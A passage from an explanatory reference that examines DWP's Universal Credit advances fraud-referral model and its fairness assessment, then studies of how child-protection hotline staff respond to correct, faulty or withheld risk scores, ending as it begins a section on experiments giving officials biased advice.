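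The rule can give opposite results for the same model, depending on whether it is applied to people who are referred or people who are not. If a model refers 2% of one group and 4.5% of another, the relative likelihood of referral is 2.25, far outside the range. But 98% of the first group and 95.5% of the second avoid referral, a relative likelihood of 0.97, which is within the range. DWP counts referrals, which is the stricter choice here and seems right, since a referral delays the payment.

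DWP urges caution about the figure of 49.24, because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data. People that age qualify only through a partner or after moving from tax credits, an older benefit. The figure still gives a rough upper limit on the share of requests the model refers, which DWP does not publish. A referral rate can't exceed 100%, so if 49.24 is about right, the rate for people aged 35 to 44 was at most 100 ÷ 49.24, or about 2%. Given the other figures in the table, the overall rate could not have been much above 4%.

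### Over-referral and "consistent" results

DWP considers a result good when the two relative likelihoods are "consistent", which in practice means both are above 1 or both are below it. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is inconsistent, because the model referred them far more often than people aged 35 to 44, but caseworkers refused them much less often.

Claimants with honest requests bear the cost. Suppose caseworkers refuse 20% of referred people aged 35 to 44. They would then refuse 11.6% of those aged 55 to 65, and the relative likelihood of a referral that ends in payment would be

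2.80 × (1 − 0.116) ÷ (1 − 0.20) ≈ 3.1

People aged 55 to 65 would be about three times as likely to face a needless review, and non-UK nationals 2.3 times as likely. Both figures are based on the false positive share, the measure that Amsterdam chose.

DWP and the National Audit Office also see the result for non-UK nationals as a problem, and the auditors describe this group as over-referred. On the outcome test, however, non-UK nationals do not appear to be over-referred, because caseworkers refused almost the same share of referred requests from both nationality groups. This is reassuring only if the caseworkers' decisions were right.

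Under the consistency test, DWP counts the result for couples as a good outcome because both of their figures are below 1. But if caseworkers refuse 20% of referred single claimants, they refuse only about 5% of referred couples, so about 95% of referred couples have their payment paused unnecessarily. The model refers couples slightly less often than single people, but on this evidence it should refer them much less often.

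### When a refusal counts as proof

All the figures for correct referrals depend on caseworkers' decisions. If caseworkers refuse honest people because the referral made them suspicious, DWP records those refusals as the model's successes. Using these figures to evaluate the model assumes that caseworkers judge claims independently of the referral, which an evaluator would want to check.

Bias among caseworkers could also hide bias in the model. In this invented example, the model is twice as accurate for UK nationals as for other people, and caseworkers refuse every fraudulent request and some honest ones.

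| Per 1,000 referrals | UK nationals | Non-UK nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, refused | 200 | 100 |
| Honest, refused | 40 | 133 |
| Honest, paid | 760 | 767 |
| All refusals | 240 | 233 |

The relative likelihood of refusal is 233 ÷ 240, or 0.97, the same as in the real assessment. Yet caseworkers wrongly refused 15% of honest non-UK nationals and 5% of honest UK nationals. This could happen without hostility, for instance if caseworkers found foreign documents harder to verify and refused when in doubt. The real figure of 0.97 could equally have come from perfect decisions. Hiding the score does not help distinguish these possibilities, because the claimant's nationality may still be visible in the file.

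The same circularity affects training, because the model was trained on past outcomes and the National Audit Office reports that DWP feeds new review outcomes back into it. If caseworkers refused some kinds of request too readily, the model would learn to refer more of them, caseworkers would refuse those too, and the model would look more accurate. The low-risk sample can limit this loop if DWP trains the model on it, because it includes decisions on requests the model would not have referred.

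#### The comparison with the random sample

DWP also reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample, which it calculates by dividing the share of high-risk requests that caseworkers refused by the share of randomly sampled requests they refused. This figure withstands general suspicion among caseworkers better than the fairness figures do. Suppose 29% of high-risk requests and 10% of sampled ones are fraudulent, and caseworkers refuse all of these. If they also refuse a tenth of the honest requests in both groups, the refusal rates become 36% and 19%, and the ratio falls from 2.9 to 1.9, which makes the model look worse. But if caseworkers can guess which requests are high risk and refuse a tenth of the honest ones only in that group, the ratio rises to 3.6.

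If the blinding works, the figure of 2.9 is therefore decent evidence that the model finds requests caseworkers would refuse anyway. It does not show that those requests were fraudulent.

DWP says the sample combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", but a sample with half of each could not produce a ratio of 2.9. Even if caseworkers refused no low-risk requests, the sample's refusal rate would be half the high-risk rate, so the ratio could not exceed 2. DWP probably draws the same fraction of each group's requests, which would make the sample resemble requests as a whole.

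On that reading, an evaluator can estimate how much the model catches:

share of refusable requests that the model refers = referral rate × 2.9

At a 4% referral rate, the model would refer about 12% of the requests that caseworkers would refuse if they reviewed every request. The true share is probably lower, since 4% is close to the maximum. Other fraud controls may catch some of the rest.

### Figures that would help

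The fairness assessment gives only the ratio of the two refusal rates, but the rates themselves would help most. A ratio of 2.9 could mean that caseworkers refuse 87% of high-risk requests and 30% of the sample, or 2.9% and 1%. In the second case, about 97 of every 100 people the model referred would have waited for a review that found no reason to refuse their request.

It would also help to know how often caseworkers refuse low-risk requests from each group. If they refused 6% from non-UK nationals and 3% from UK nationals, either the model had missed more fraud among non-UK nationals or caseworkers were harsher on them. A second caseworker could help show which by reviewing those files without seeing the first decision or, preferably, the claimant's nationality. DWP has the data to compare refusal rates but did not include the comparison in the assessment. It might have to pool several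 years of data, because a sample of 1,000 low-risk requests with 200 from non-UK nationals would contain only 12 refusals in that group at a rate of 6%.

DWP could also check its refusals by reporting how many refused claimants later asked again and received an advance, won an appeal, or received Universal Credit after proving their identity and circumstances. A high share would cast doubt on the refusals, although some of these claimants would have corrected a false statement in the meantime. The assessment does not include these figures either.

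### The characteristics DWP could not test

Britain's Equality Act lists nine protected characteristics, including race, sex, disability and age. Of these, DWP tested only age, which it can calculate from the date of birth on every claim. Information about the others comes from an optional questionnaire, and DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have answered. Too few of the claimants the model referred had answered. DWP also analysed nationality, couple status and reported illness, but says that none of these can stand in for a protected characteristic. That is debatable for nationality, which the Act includes in its definition of race.

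The 70% rule is sensible but limited. If 600 of 1,000 referred people state their ethnicity and 60 of them belong to a minority group, that group's share of the 1,000 could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 400 belong to it, to 46%, if all of them do. People who commit fraud may also be less willing to answer, which would distort any comparison of refusals.

But DWP does not need answers from every claimant. It could randomly select a few thousand people the model scored, including enough who were referred, and contact them repeatedly after their decisions until most had replied. In evidence to Parliament quoted by Trendall, Amnesty International argues that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". They are untestable with the data DWP now holds, but DWP could fix that by running such a survey.

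An earlier assessment, from February 2024, had already found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity that has pressed DWP for years to explain how it judges whether its systems are fair, obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the assessment relied on a human always making the decision but did not mention automation bias. The magazine asked DWP whether it had examined this risk but received no answer before publication.

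### Savings, delays and secrecy

DWP concludes that there are "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it is reasonable to keep the model running while retraining it. It points out that asking everyone for evidence instead would burden far more honest claimants. The median delay for people whom the model referred and caseworkers then approved was one day, the same as for other fraud checks. That is a reasonable defence for the typical case, but the median gives little information about the longest waits. It would still be one day if 51 of every 100 people waited a day and the other 49 waited two weeks.

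The savings are small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from DWP's most senior official to the parliamentary committee that examines public spending, puts them at less than £5.0 million over three years from around 7,000 refused requests, or at most about £710 per refusal. The National Audit Office puts them at £4.4 million and reports that DWP cannot separate the model's costs from its wider spending on data analysis, so nobody can say whether the model saves more than it costs. Wrongful refusals also count as savings. If caseworkers refused one in five referrals, 7,000 refusals would mean that another 28,000 people had their payments paused before caseworkers approved their requests.

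Schofield argues that DWP's controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud indirectly. DWP estimated fraud in advances at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and at up to £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap too much to firmly establish that fraud has fallen since the model's launch, let alone what the model contributed. Schofield also says DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent. The model's random sample could provide a rough estimate if DWP added a second review of the decisions.

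Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the savings raise questions about whether the model is proportionate. She had earlier accused DWP of a "hurt first, fix later" approach. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, goes further and calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias. A halt would spare honest claimants the model's referrals, but caseworkers and other controls would still choose whom to check. DWP has published no comparison of how fairly they do so.

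Critics have a stronger case about secrecy. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examined 51 information requests about DWP's fraud detection tools and found that DWP had fully answered only seven. In December 2025 DWP published a transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which withholds the model's architecture, its training data and how often DWP uses it, on the grounds that these details could help fraudsters. That is a plausible reason to hide the features and the threshold, but it is hard to see how a fraudster could exploit the overall refusal rate in a random sample.

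### Developments in 2026

On 10 July 2026 DWP's permanent secretary wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about an effectiveness assessment of the model. The committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on 3 September. Effectiveness is a separate matter from fairness. DWP had also promised a new fairness analysis once it had retrained the model, but it does not appear to have published one.

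In August the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, closed an inquiry into the model. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reports that DWP shared partly classified information, which satisfied the IMA that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. The IMA concluded that the EU citizens it protects faced no increased risk of disadvantage. Leaving out nationality does not guarantee equal treatment, however. A model in Amsterdam left it out and still wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants. DWP's figure of 2.27 covers all non-UK nationals, so the rate for EU citizens could be higher or lower.

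In October, an opposition MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what proportion staff upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The minister replied that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. This may be accurate, because DWP does not count a caseworker's review of an advance as an investigation, but the minister did not mention the referrals that the advances model makes.

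DWP is now testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that staff will make all the decisions. DWP has so far chosen these claims with simple rules and some random selection, and the National Audit Office found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect. A random sample for DWP's official fraud statistics found errors in 24% of claims. This does not prove the rules were worse than chance, because the statistics count errors as small as 10p while the reviews look for larger ones. To judge the new model, DWP will need the same staff to review both the model's selections and a random sample, by the same standard and without knowing how each claim was chosen.

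## Child-protection hotlines: what staff do when the score is wrong or withheld

DWP has published no comparison of decisions made with and without its model's score. Such comparisons exist for several American child-protection agencies, some planned and others made possible by software faults. Staff at these agencies made decisions about real families after seeing a correct score, a wrong score or no score. Their decisions are not about benefits, but they provide some of the best evidence on whether officials follow a tool. Laboratory and survey experiments give researchers more control, but participants' mistakes do not leave a child in danger.

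### The screening decision

When someone calls a hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, staff decide whether to send an investigator or close the matter. An investigation can be intrusive and can end with a child in foster care, but wrongly deciding not to investigate can leave a child with an abuser. Agencies cannot visit every family, so each needless investigation also takes time that another child may need.

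Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving its hotline staff a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool uses county records on the people named in a call, such as past child-protection cases, criminal justice records and use of public benefits, to predict how likely each child is to enter foster care or be the subject of another call. It converts the prediction into a score from 1 to 20. The screener, the employee who handles the call, sees the highest score for any child involved.

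If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the screen shows the label "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the call. Despite the label, staff can and often do decide against an investigation. According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's human services department, screeners can always treat the score as one part of a wider assessment.

### A fault that displayed wrong scores

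For more than two years after the launch, a software fault gave the model some wrong inputs. Database queries often returned zero when the family's records contained another value, so a parent with several earlier cases might appear to have none. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to correct, but some were far too low and a few were too high. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could open the county's records, which were accurate.

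In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) reran the model with the correct inputs to get the score each screener should have seen. They compared it with the score shown on screen for 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 in which staff had a free choice. The recalculated score may not exactly match what a working tool would have shown, because records change. For example, staff may have named a different person as the perpetrator after the call.

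With both a displayed score and a correct score for each call, an evaluator can make two comparisons. The first is between calls with the same displayed score, to see whether decisions vary with the correct score. If screeners relied only on the displayed score, they would send the same share of these calls for investigation whether it was right or wrong. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when that score was too low and around 30% otherwise, so they must have used other information.

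This does not rule out deference. Suppose screeners would investigate 80% of a group of serious calls if they saw the correct score of 18, but the tool displays 13 and they investigate only 60%. They also investigate 30% of the calls correctly scored 13. Staff seem to be correcting the tool's errors well, because they investigate the wrongly scored calls twice as often, but the wrong score has still led them to drop 20 in every 100 serious calls.

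The other comparison can detect this because it holds the correct score fixed and shows whether decisions depend on the displayed one. It is close to the measure of influence at the start of this reference. De-Arteaga and colleagues made this comparison for calls whose correct foster-care score was 18 or more. Screeners investigated about the same share of these calls whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

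Screeners found scores that were too high harder to correct, as the calls near the supervisor's threshold suggest.

| Calls after the launch | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct foster-care score of 18 or more | 71% |
| Displayed foster-care score of 18 or more | 66% |
| Displayed score of 18 or more, correct score below 18 | 57% |

Staff investigated fewer of the wrongly labelled calls, as they should have, but they still investigated 57% of them, compared with about 45% of all calls. The figures do not show how many of those investigations the label caused, because many of these calls probably should have scored 16 or 17, and staff might have investigated them anyway. When the displayed score was below the highest range, overestimates made little visible difference to decisions.

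#### What the fault cannot establish

The errors did not occur at random. A false zero changes a family's score only if the family has a history for it to erase, so the largest underestimates probably involved families with long records. Screeners may have investigated these families because of the records or what the caller said, without noticing that the score was wrong. The study can show that screeners depended less on the score than one might fear, but not that they detected its mistakes.

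Before the launch, screeners investigated 58% of the calls that would have scored 18 or more, and afterwards they investigated 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the increase to the tool. But if the displayed score had caused it, the rate for calls with wrongly low scores should have stayed closer to 58%, and it did not. Perhaps introducing the tool made screeners look harder at family history in every call. Or the calls with large errors may have been more serious than other calls with the same correct score, which would hide some of the screeners' deference to the displayed score.

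The correct score is only a prediction, so agreement with it does not prove that a decision was right. Investigators' later actions provide some outside support. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low and to 15% of the others. This evidence is not fully independent, because investigators could see the same family history as the screeners.

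Other agencies could repeat this study with little work whenever they find a fault in a tool, provided they have saved the output that staff saw, the inputs behind it and the version of the model. Rerunning the tool later recovers only the correct output, so an agency that overwrites its old scores can't compare them with the correct ones.

### Do experienced staff correct it better?

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that screeners could work around the fault because they had learned the job before the tool existed. If so, the protection would disappear as they left. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), using a longer run of data from the same hotline. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 calls both before and after the launch, with 16 junior screeners who had started after it and 49 temporary staff.

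Junior screeners followed the score a little more closely than senior ones. Among otherwise similar calls, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior ones. Senior screeners were also more likely to investigate at every score, by an estimated gap of nearly 10 percentage points at a score of 1 and about 4 at a score of 20. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex calls to experienced staff, which might explain part of this gap.

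But senior and junior screeners were about equally good at correcting wrong scores. Among calls below the supervisor's threshold, those whose score was too low were investigated more often than those for which the same displayed score was correct, by 14 points for senior screeners and 15 for junior ones. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. This is reassuring about new staff, although the junior screeners could have learned from colleagues beside them who remembered the old process.

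The correction was also smaller once the study controlled for the month, the supervisor and the features of the call. Over all calls, the increase for underestimated scores was then 12 points, compared with 27 in the raw data. For overestimated scores, the fall was under 4 points. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may care more about missing a child in danger than about investigating needlessly, and that overestimates may be harder to spot.

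#### A racial gap that the fault created

The fault made displayed scores too high more often for white children than for Black children. Comparing decisions about Black and white children with the same displayed score would therefore have meant comparing children with different levels of risk. For example, the correct score behind a displayed 12 might have been 15 for a Black child and 10 for a white child.

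On that comparison, screeners were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child. Once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for whether the score was too high or too low, the gap was 0.2 points. An auditor who did not know about the display fault would have reported a bias that mostly came from it.

After the county repaired the tool in February 2019, a gap of 5.5 points remained at the same score, so the fault cannot explain the whole gap. The gap fell to 0.7 points, a difference well within what chance could produce, when the model included features of the call, such as the number and type of allegations. As with the translators in GAO's study of disability hearings, controlling for such features can explain a gap but can also hide bias. If people report Black families more readily or describe more allegations against them, the resulting difference is counted as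 a legitimate difference between calls.

### Scores shown to some teams by lottery

A randomised trial avoids most of the doubts about the Allegheny fault, because chance decides which cases come with a score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports one that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five people met each weekday morning and had to agree on whether to investigate.

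For about half of the families, chosen at random, a team member could look up a score after someone had read the allegation aloud. For the rest, the same screen showed nothing. The tool predicted foster-care placement from past records and did not use the new allegation. Families kept their original assignment if someone reported them again, so teams were never supposed to see a score for the comparison group, but changes in family structure made the tool available for 80 children in that group. Staff knew about the trial and could ignore the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

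#### Same number of investigations, different children

Teams investigated about 30% of cases with or without the tool, and they did not investigate more of the children with high scores when they had it. An evaluator who checked only whether decisions agreed with the score would have concluded that the teams ignored it.

In the hospital records, however, children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions with an injury. That estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%. A broader index of six kinds of hospital visit that doctors associate with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance but not the way of combining them. When they instead counted each relevant visit once,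 the fall was 13% and the evidence was weaker (p = 0.10).

A score can change which children staff investigate without changing the proportion they investigate at any score. Suppose teams investigate 30 of every 100 children who score 18, with or without the tool. Without it, 10 of the 30 are in serious danger. With it, the teams pick different children, and 15 of the 30 are in serious danger.

Two findings fit that account. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when the teams had the score, though this result is significant only at the 10% level. Among children they decided to investigate, the child-protection agency (CPS) found an injury in about 11% of cases when the teams had the score and 6% when they did not. The CPS investigators did not normally see the score, so it probably did not prompt them to look harder.

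Grimon and Mills searched the teams' notes for clues to how a score based on old records might help staff choose better among new allegations. When teams had the tool, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "prior", "new" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, staff didn't have to piece together the family's history and could think about what had changed. The notes are consistent with this, but word counts are a rough guide to what a team was thinking. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded staff to consider the past.

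#### Gaps between groups

In the comparison group, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children had more of the hospital visits counted in the index than other children, although the estimate for Black children was imprecise. The tool appeared to shrink these gaps by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how a statistical command handled their variables. The corrected results provide some evidence that the tool did not widen the gaps, but much weaker evidence that it narrowed them.

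Among children with below-average scores in the study, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the tool, the rates were similar. But the study included only 170 Black children, and one of the groups compared had just 23, so a few cases could have changed the figure a lot. Across all scores, the investigation rate for Black children fell by an estimated 13 percentage points with the tool, but this estimate is imprecise.

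Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under this rule, the county would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the staff did. On harm to children, teams with the tool did slightly better than the rule, even under assumptions that favoured the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The abstract's claim that people and algorithm together would outperform automation is therefore too strong with respect to harm.

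A newer trial found a more visible response to high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County received a score in 4,752 referrals over 14 months. When supervisors had the score, the county placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the scores widened racial gaps. These supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, so the results may not apply to the first decision on a call.

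### Scores shown only in the morning

In another large county in the western United States, a technical limit in the case management system meant that teams could see a new risk score, introduced in December 2021, in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this accident to look for the score's effects in about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023.

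Morning and afternoon teams might have differed anyway. The usual solution is a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the gap that existed before the tool:

effect = (morning − afternoon, after launch) − (morning − afternoon, before launch)

After the launch, teams investigated 48% of morning cases and 37% of afternoon ones, a gap of 11 points. The tool's effect is this gap minus the gap before the launch. An earlier gap of 11 points would mean the tool had no effect, a gap of 15 would mean it reduced investigations by 4 points, and a gap of 5 would mean it increased them by 6.

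According to its abstract, the study uses this design. But in the limitations section, the researchers explain that the records' timestamps were unreliable, so they could not tell morning from afternoon sessions throughout the period or make a difference-in-differences estimate. The study mostly compares cases after the launch, with statistical controls. Physical abuse, neglect and drug cases did not arrive evenly through the day, and staff could choose whether to consult the score even in the morning.

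The main findings are only suggestive. Use of the tool was associated with fewer investigations of low-risk and medium-risk cases, by roughly 9 percentage points in the model with the most controls, and with no clear change for high-risk cases. There was almost no difference for cases with very low scores, which is odd if low scores work by reassuring staff. The raw figures point the other way, since teams investigated 46% of cases when they used the tool and 39% when they did not.

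Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the effects faded, even though staff consulted the score more often over time. They suggest that staff had either learned from it or stopped taking it seriously. These explanations have opposite implications for an agency, and the decisions and usage figures are consistent with both. Briefly hiding the score again might help show which is right, because staff who had learned from the tool should keep deciding as they did with it, at least for a while.

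A smaller part of the study provides stronger evidence. The screen gave each range of scores a colour, so cases just below and just above a boundary had nearly the same predicted risk but different colours. Crossing from orange to red, the highest category, made an investigation more likely. Most other boundaries had no effect, and crossing from "very low" to "low" made an investigation less likely, which makes little sense as a response to risk. The study tested several boundaries and outcomes, so one or two differences could have appeared by chance.

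### Did the model widen racial gaps?

Screeners in Allegheny made decisions without a score before the tool launched, so their earlier decisions provide a baseline like the one Amsterdam built for its caseworkers. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared calls about Black and white children from 2010 to 2020. They also calculated scores for calls made before the launch, so they could compare children with similar predicted risk before and after it.

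Before the launch, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child. The gap was 6 points among children with the same score, and between 8.8 and 10.5 points among children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which the researchers had to estimate. The score therefore seems to account for more of the gap than future maltreatment does. One explanation is that Black families had higher scores than their later risk justified, perhaps because past contact with the authorities raises the score. If so, treating families with equal scores equally would still leave some bias.

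After the launch, the overall gap in investigations narrowed by 3.3 points. The gap in the share of children removed from home within three months narrowed by about half, or 1.7 points. Both changes were largest among high-risk calls, for which the tool recommends an investigation by default.

The results could be misleading if something else changed around August 2016 and affected Black and white families differently. For investigations, the researchers checked that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. For removals, they added a comparison with abuse allegations, which state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. If the racial gap had narrowed for unrelated reasons, it should have narrowed among those allegations too. The results were similar with and without this comparison.

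The software fault lasted until February 2019, a large part of the period after the launch, and made displayed scores too high more often for white children than for Black children. Some of the narrowing might therefore have come from the fault rather than from the tool working as designed.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also found fewer false positives and false negatives for both races, but they defined these errors by whether a removal followed. The agency and a court decide on removals, so this reference answer may carry some of the bias the study was meant to measure. The hospital records in the Colorado trial are better in that respect. Vaithianathan, who co-authored this study and the one on morning sessions, also helped to develop the tool that Grimon and Mills tested. This is no reason to reject the findings, but they would be more convincing if people who had no part in building the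 tools replicated them.

### What staff say about the score

Decision records show what a team did with a case, but not what its members thought of the score. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The recordings came from a separate randomised trial, so only some of the teams had a score. Those teams were told to discuss the report and reach a view before looking up the score.

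Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and dismissed those in between. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another thought middling scores were useless. The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score later entered foster care, which could have helped staff interpret a 12, but nobody discussed it. An adjudicator who must approve or refuse a claim might also dismiss a middling fraud score.

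When the score agreed with the team's view, staff took it as confirmation and moved on. They usually explained away scores that disagreed, saying that the tool gave too much weight to the past or to things like alcohol, or that it lacked information about the family's present circumstances. A high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, the team had decided to take no action, but a score of 20 led a caseworker to say that somebody needed to talk to the family.

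Because the teams reached a view before seeing any score, the transcripts can show a change of mind that an ordinary case file would miss. Teams changed their minds on two of the 207 reports, or 1%. Many teams had no score to look at, so the rate among those that did is higher, but still low.

#### Reasons that may not be the cause

Some of the objections were sound. The tool did leave out the current allegation, so a child with a new injury and no history could receive a low score. The same limitation applied when the score matched the team's view, but Eiermann and colleagues never heard anyone criticise a matching score. This suggests that staff often looked for a flaw because they disagreed with the score, even when the flaw was real.

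Staff also gave reasons based on mistaken beliefs about the tool. Some expected a high score because a parent had a criminal record, but the Douglas County model did not use criminal records. If asked why they had overridden the score, these caseworkers could have given a confident but inaccurate explanation. Agencies that require a written reason for each override are likely to receive some explanations like this.

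Influence that staff don't voice is harder to study. A team that knows a score is coming may discuss family history more thoroughly from the start, or avoid a decision that it expects the score to contradict. The transcript would then show no influence. Staff also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have discouraged them from just accepting the tool's answer. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that staff censored themselves much, because they chatted freely about their private lives, but people who gossip on camera could still avoid being seen not doing their jobs.

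The researchers tested statistically whether scores were related to decisions and found no relationship, but the estimate is too imprecise to settle much. Given its standard error, a ten-point increase in the score could cut the odds of an investigation by more than half or raise them by nearly 80%. The Colorado trial also found that a score can be useful even when the investigation rate does not rise with it.

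### Why the results differ

None of these studies found that staff followed the score automatically, but the studies differ on how much it changed decisions. In Allegheny, decisions matched the score more closely after the launch, and staff investigated more high-risk cases. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the match between decisions and scores hardly changed, but children seemed to do better. In Douglas County, staff rarely changed their minds.

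One likely reason is that the counties had different rules for using the score. Allegheny made investigation the default at high scores and required a supervisor's approval for exceptions, while the two Colorado counties offered the score as information. The racial gap in Allegheny also narrowed most where the default applied. But the counties differ in many other ways, and Allegheny's screeners investigated high-risk calls at much the same rate even when the fault had removed the label. A county would have to randomise the default to measure its effect.

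When staff see the score may also matter. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the team saw it after hearing the allegation but before settling on a response. In Douglas County, staff saw it after reaching a view, when they already had a position to defend. Deciding first protects independence and makes deference easier to measure, but staff may then ignore good advice. No study has yet randomised the order in these meetings, so any effect of order remains a guess.

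The order could also help to reconcile the Douglas County transcripts with the fall in injuries in the other trial, which would otherwise be hard to believe. The estimated fall is 3.4 injury admissions per 100 children. If the score led teams to investigate 5 children in every 100 whom they would otherwise have left alone, and to leave alone 5 others, each new investigation would have had to prevent about 0.7 admissions. The average child in the comparison group had only 0.17. That is possible if the teams found the few children in greatest danger, but it seems more likely to me that the true effect is towards the smaller end of the confidence interval.

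### How far this carries over to benefit claims

Screeners and teams had information the score lacked, because they heard the allegation and, in Allegheny, could open accurate records when the tool was using false zeros. But a benefits tool often uses the same form and payslips as the adjudicator. If an employer has reported the wrong earnings, the tool and the adjudicator may both be wrong, and independent thinking won't reveal the error. Grimon and Mills think that knowing exactly what the tool left out may have helped staff. A benefits agency could also tell its adjudicators what its tool leaves out, if it does leave something out.

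Allegheny's screeners were good at catching serious cases that were scored too low, but much worse at dismissing cases that were scored too high. In a fraud check, a score that is too high means an honest claimant is wrongly flagged. The hotline evidence that staff correct errors is therefore weakest for the mistake that would worry a claimant most. Staff who fear missing an abused child may behave differently from staff who fear paying an ineligible claim, so the imbalance might be larger or smaller in a benefits office.

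Most adjudicators decide alone, but the Colorado teams had several people in the room, any of whom could object to the score. They spent about 12 minutes on a report in Douglas County. In Grimon and Mills's trial, larger teams had bigger reductions in some group gaps, but team size was not randomly assigned. Allegheny's supervisors review screeners' recommendations and must approve closing a high-scoring call, so a final decision against the score may reflect the supervisor's judgement as much as the screener's. A benefits agency with a similar arrangement should record both people's views before they confer, so that it can tell whose independence it is measuring.

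Child-protection researchers can also use hospital records to learn about cases that staff closed. A child whom nobody investigated may still be taken to hospital, where staff don't know the score. Benefits agencies rarely have such an outside record. They could copy the Colorado trial to find out whether a tool changes adjudicators' decisions, but they would need experts to decide the same claims again to learn whether the changes were improvements.

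## Experiments that give officials biased advice

The display fault in Allegheny did not affect calls at random, which made the screeners' responses hard to interpret. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the advice each person sees. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre did this with hiring and lending professionals, who received either a fair or a discriminatory tool. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did the same with Dutch citizens and civil servants, who received a score that contradicted other evidence. None of the participants were deciding benefit claims, and their answers had little or no consequence.

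### A fair tool and a discriminatory one

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants came from a group of 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and then played a trust game. In the game they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. Human-resources staff earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

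All the professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third decided from these facts alone, as a baseline. The rest also saw grades from a tool trained on the 528 applicants' results. The discriminatory version of the tool used all six facts and favoured men and Germans. The other version is called "fair" because of its inputs, which left out gender and nationality, and not because of its results. Gaudeul and colleagues had first tried reweighting the data, as Amsterdam did, but could not get satisfactory results for both traits at once.

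The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Before choosing, participants rated how important each fact was to them, from 0 to 3, and said which type of applicant they preferred. The researchers multiplied each importance rating by a number from −1 to 1 that represented the direction of the preference. Someone who preferred women and considered gender highly important scored 3, and someone who preferred men but considered gender of low importance scored −1. With these scores, the researchers could check whether people's own preferences affected how they used the tool. The scores could not replace observing what people chose, however. Although 51% of all participants said they preferred men, those without a tool chose women more often.

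### How much participants followed the tool

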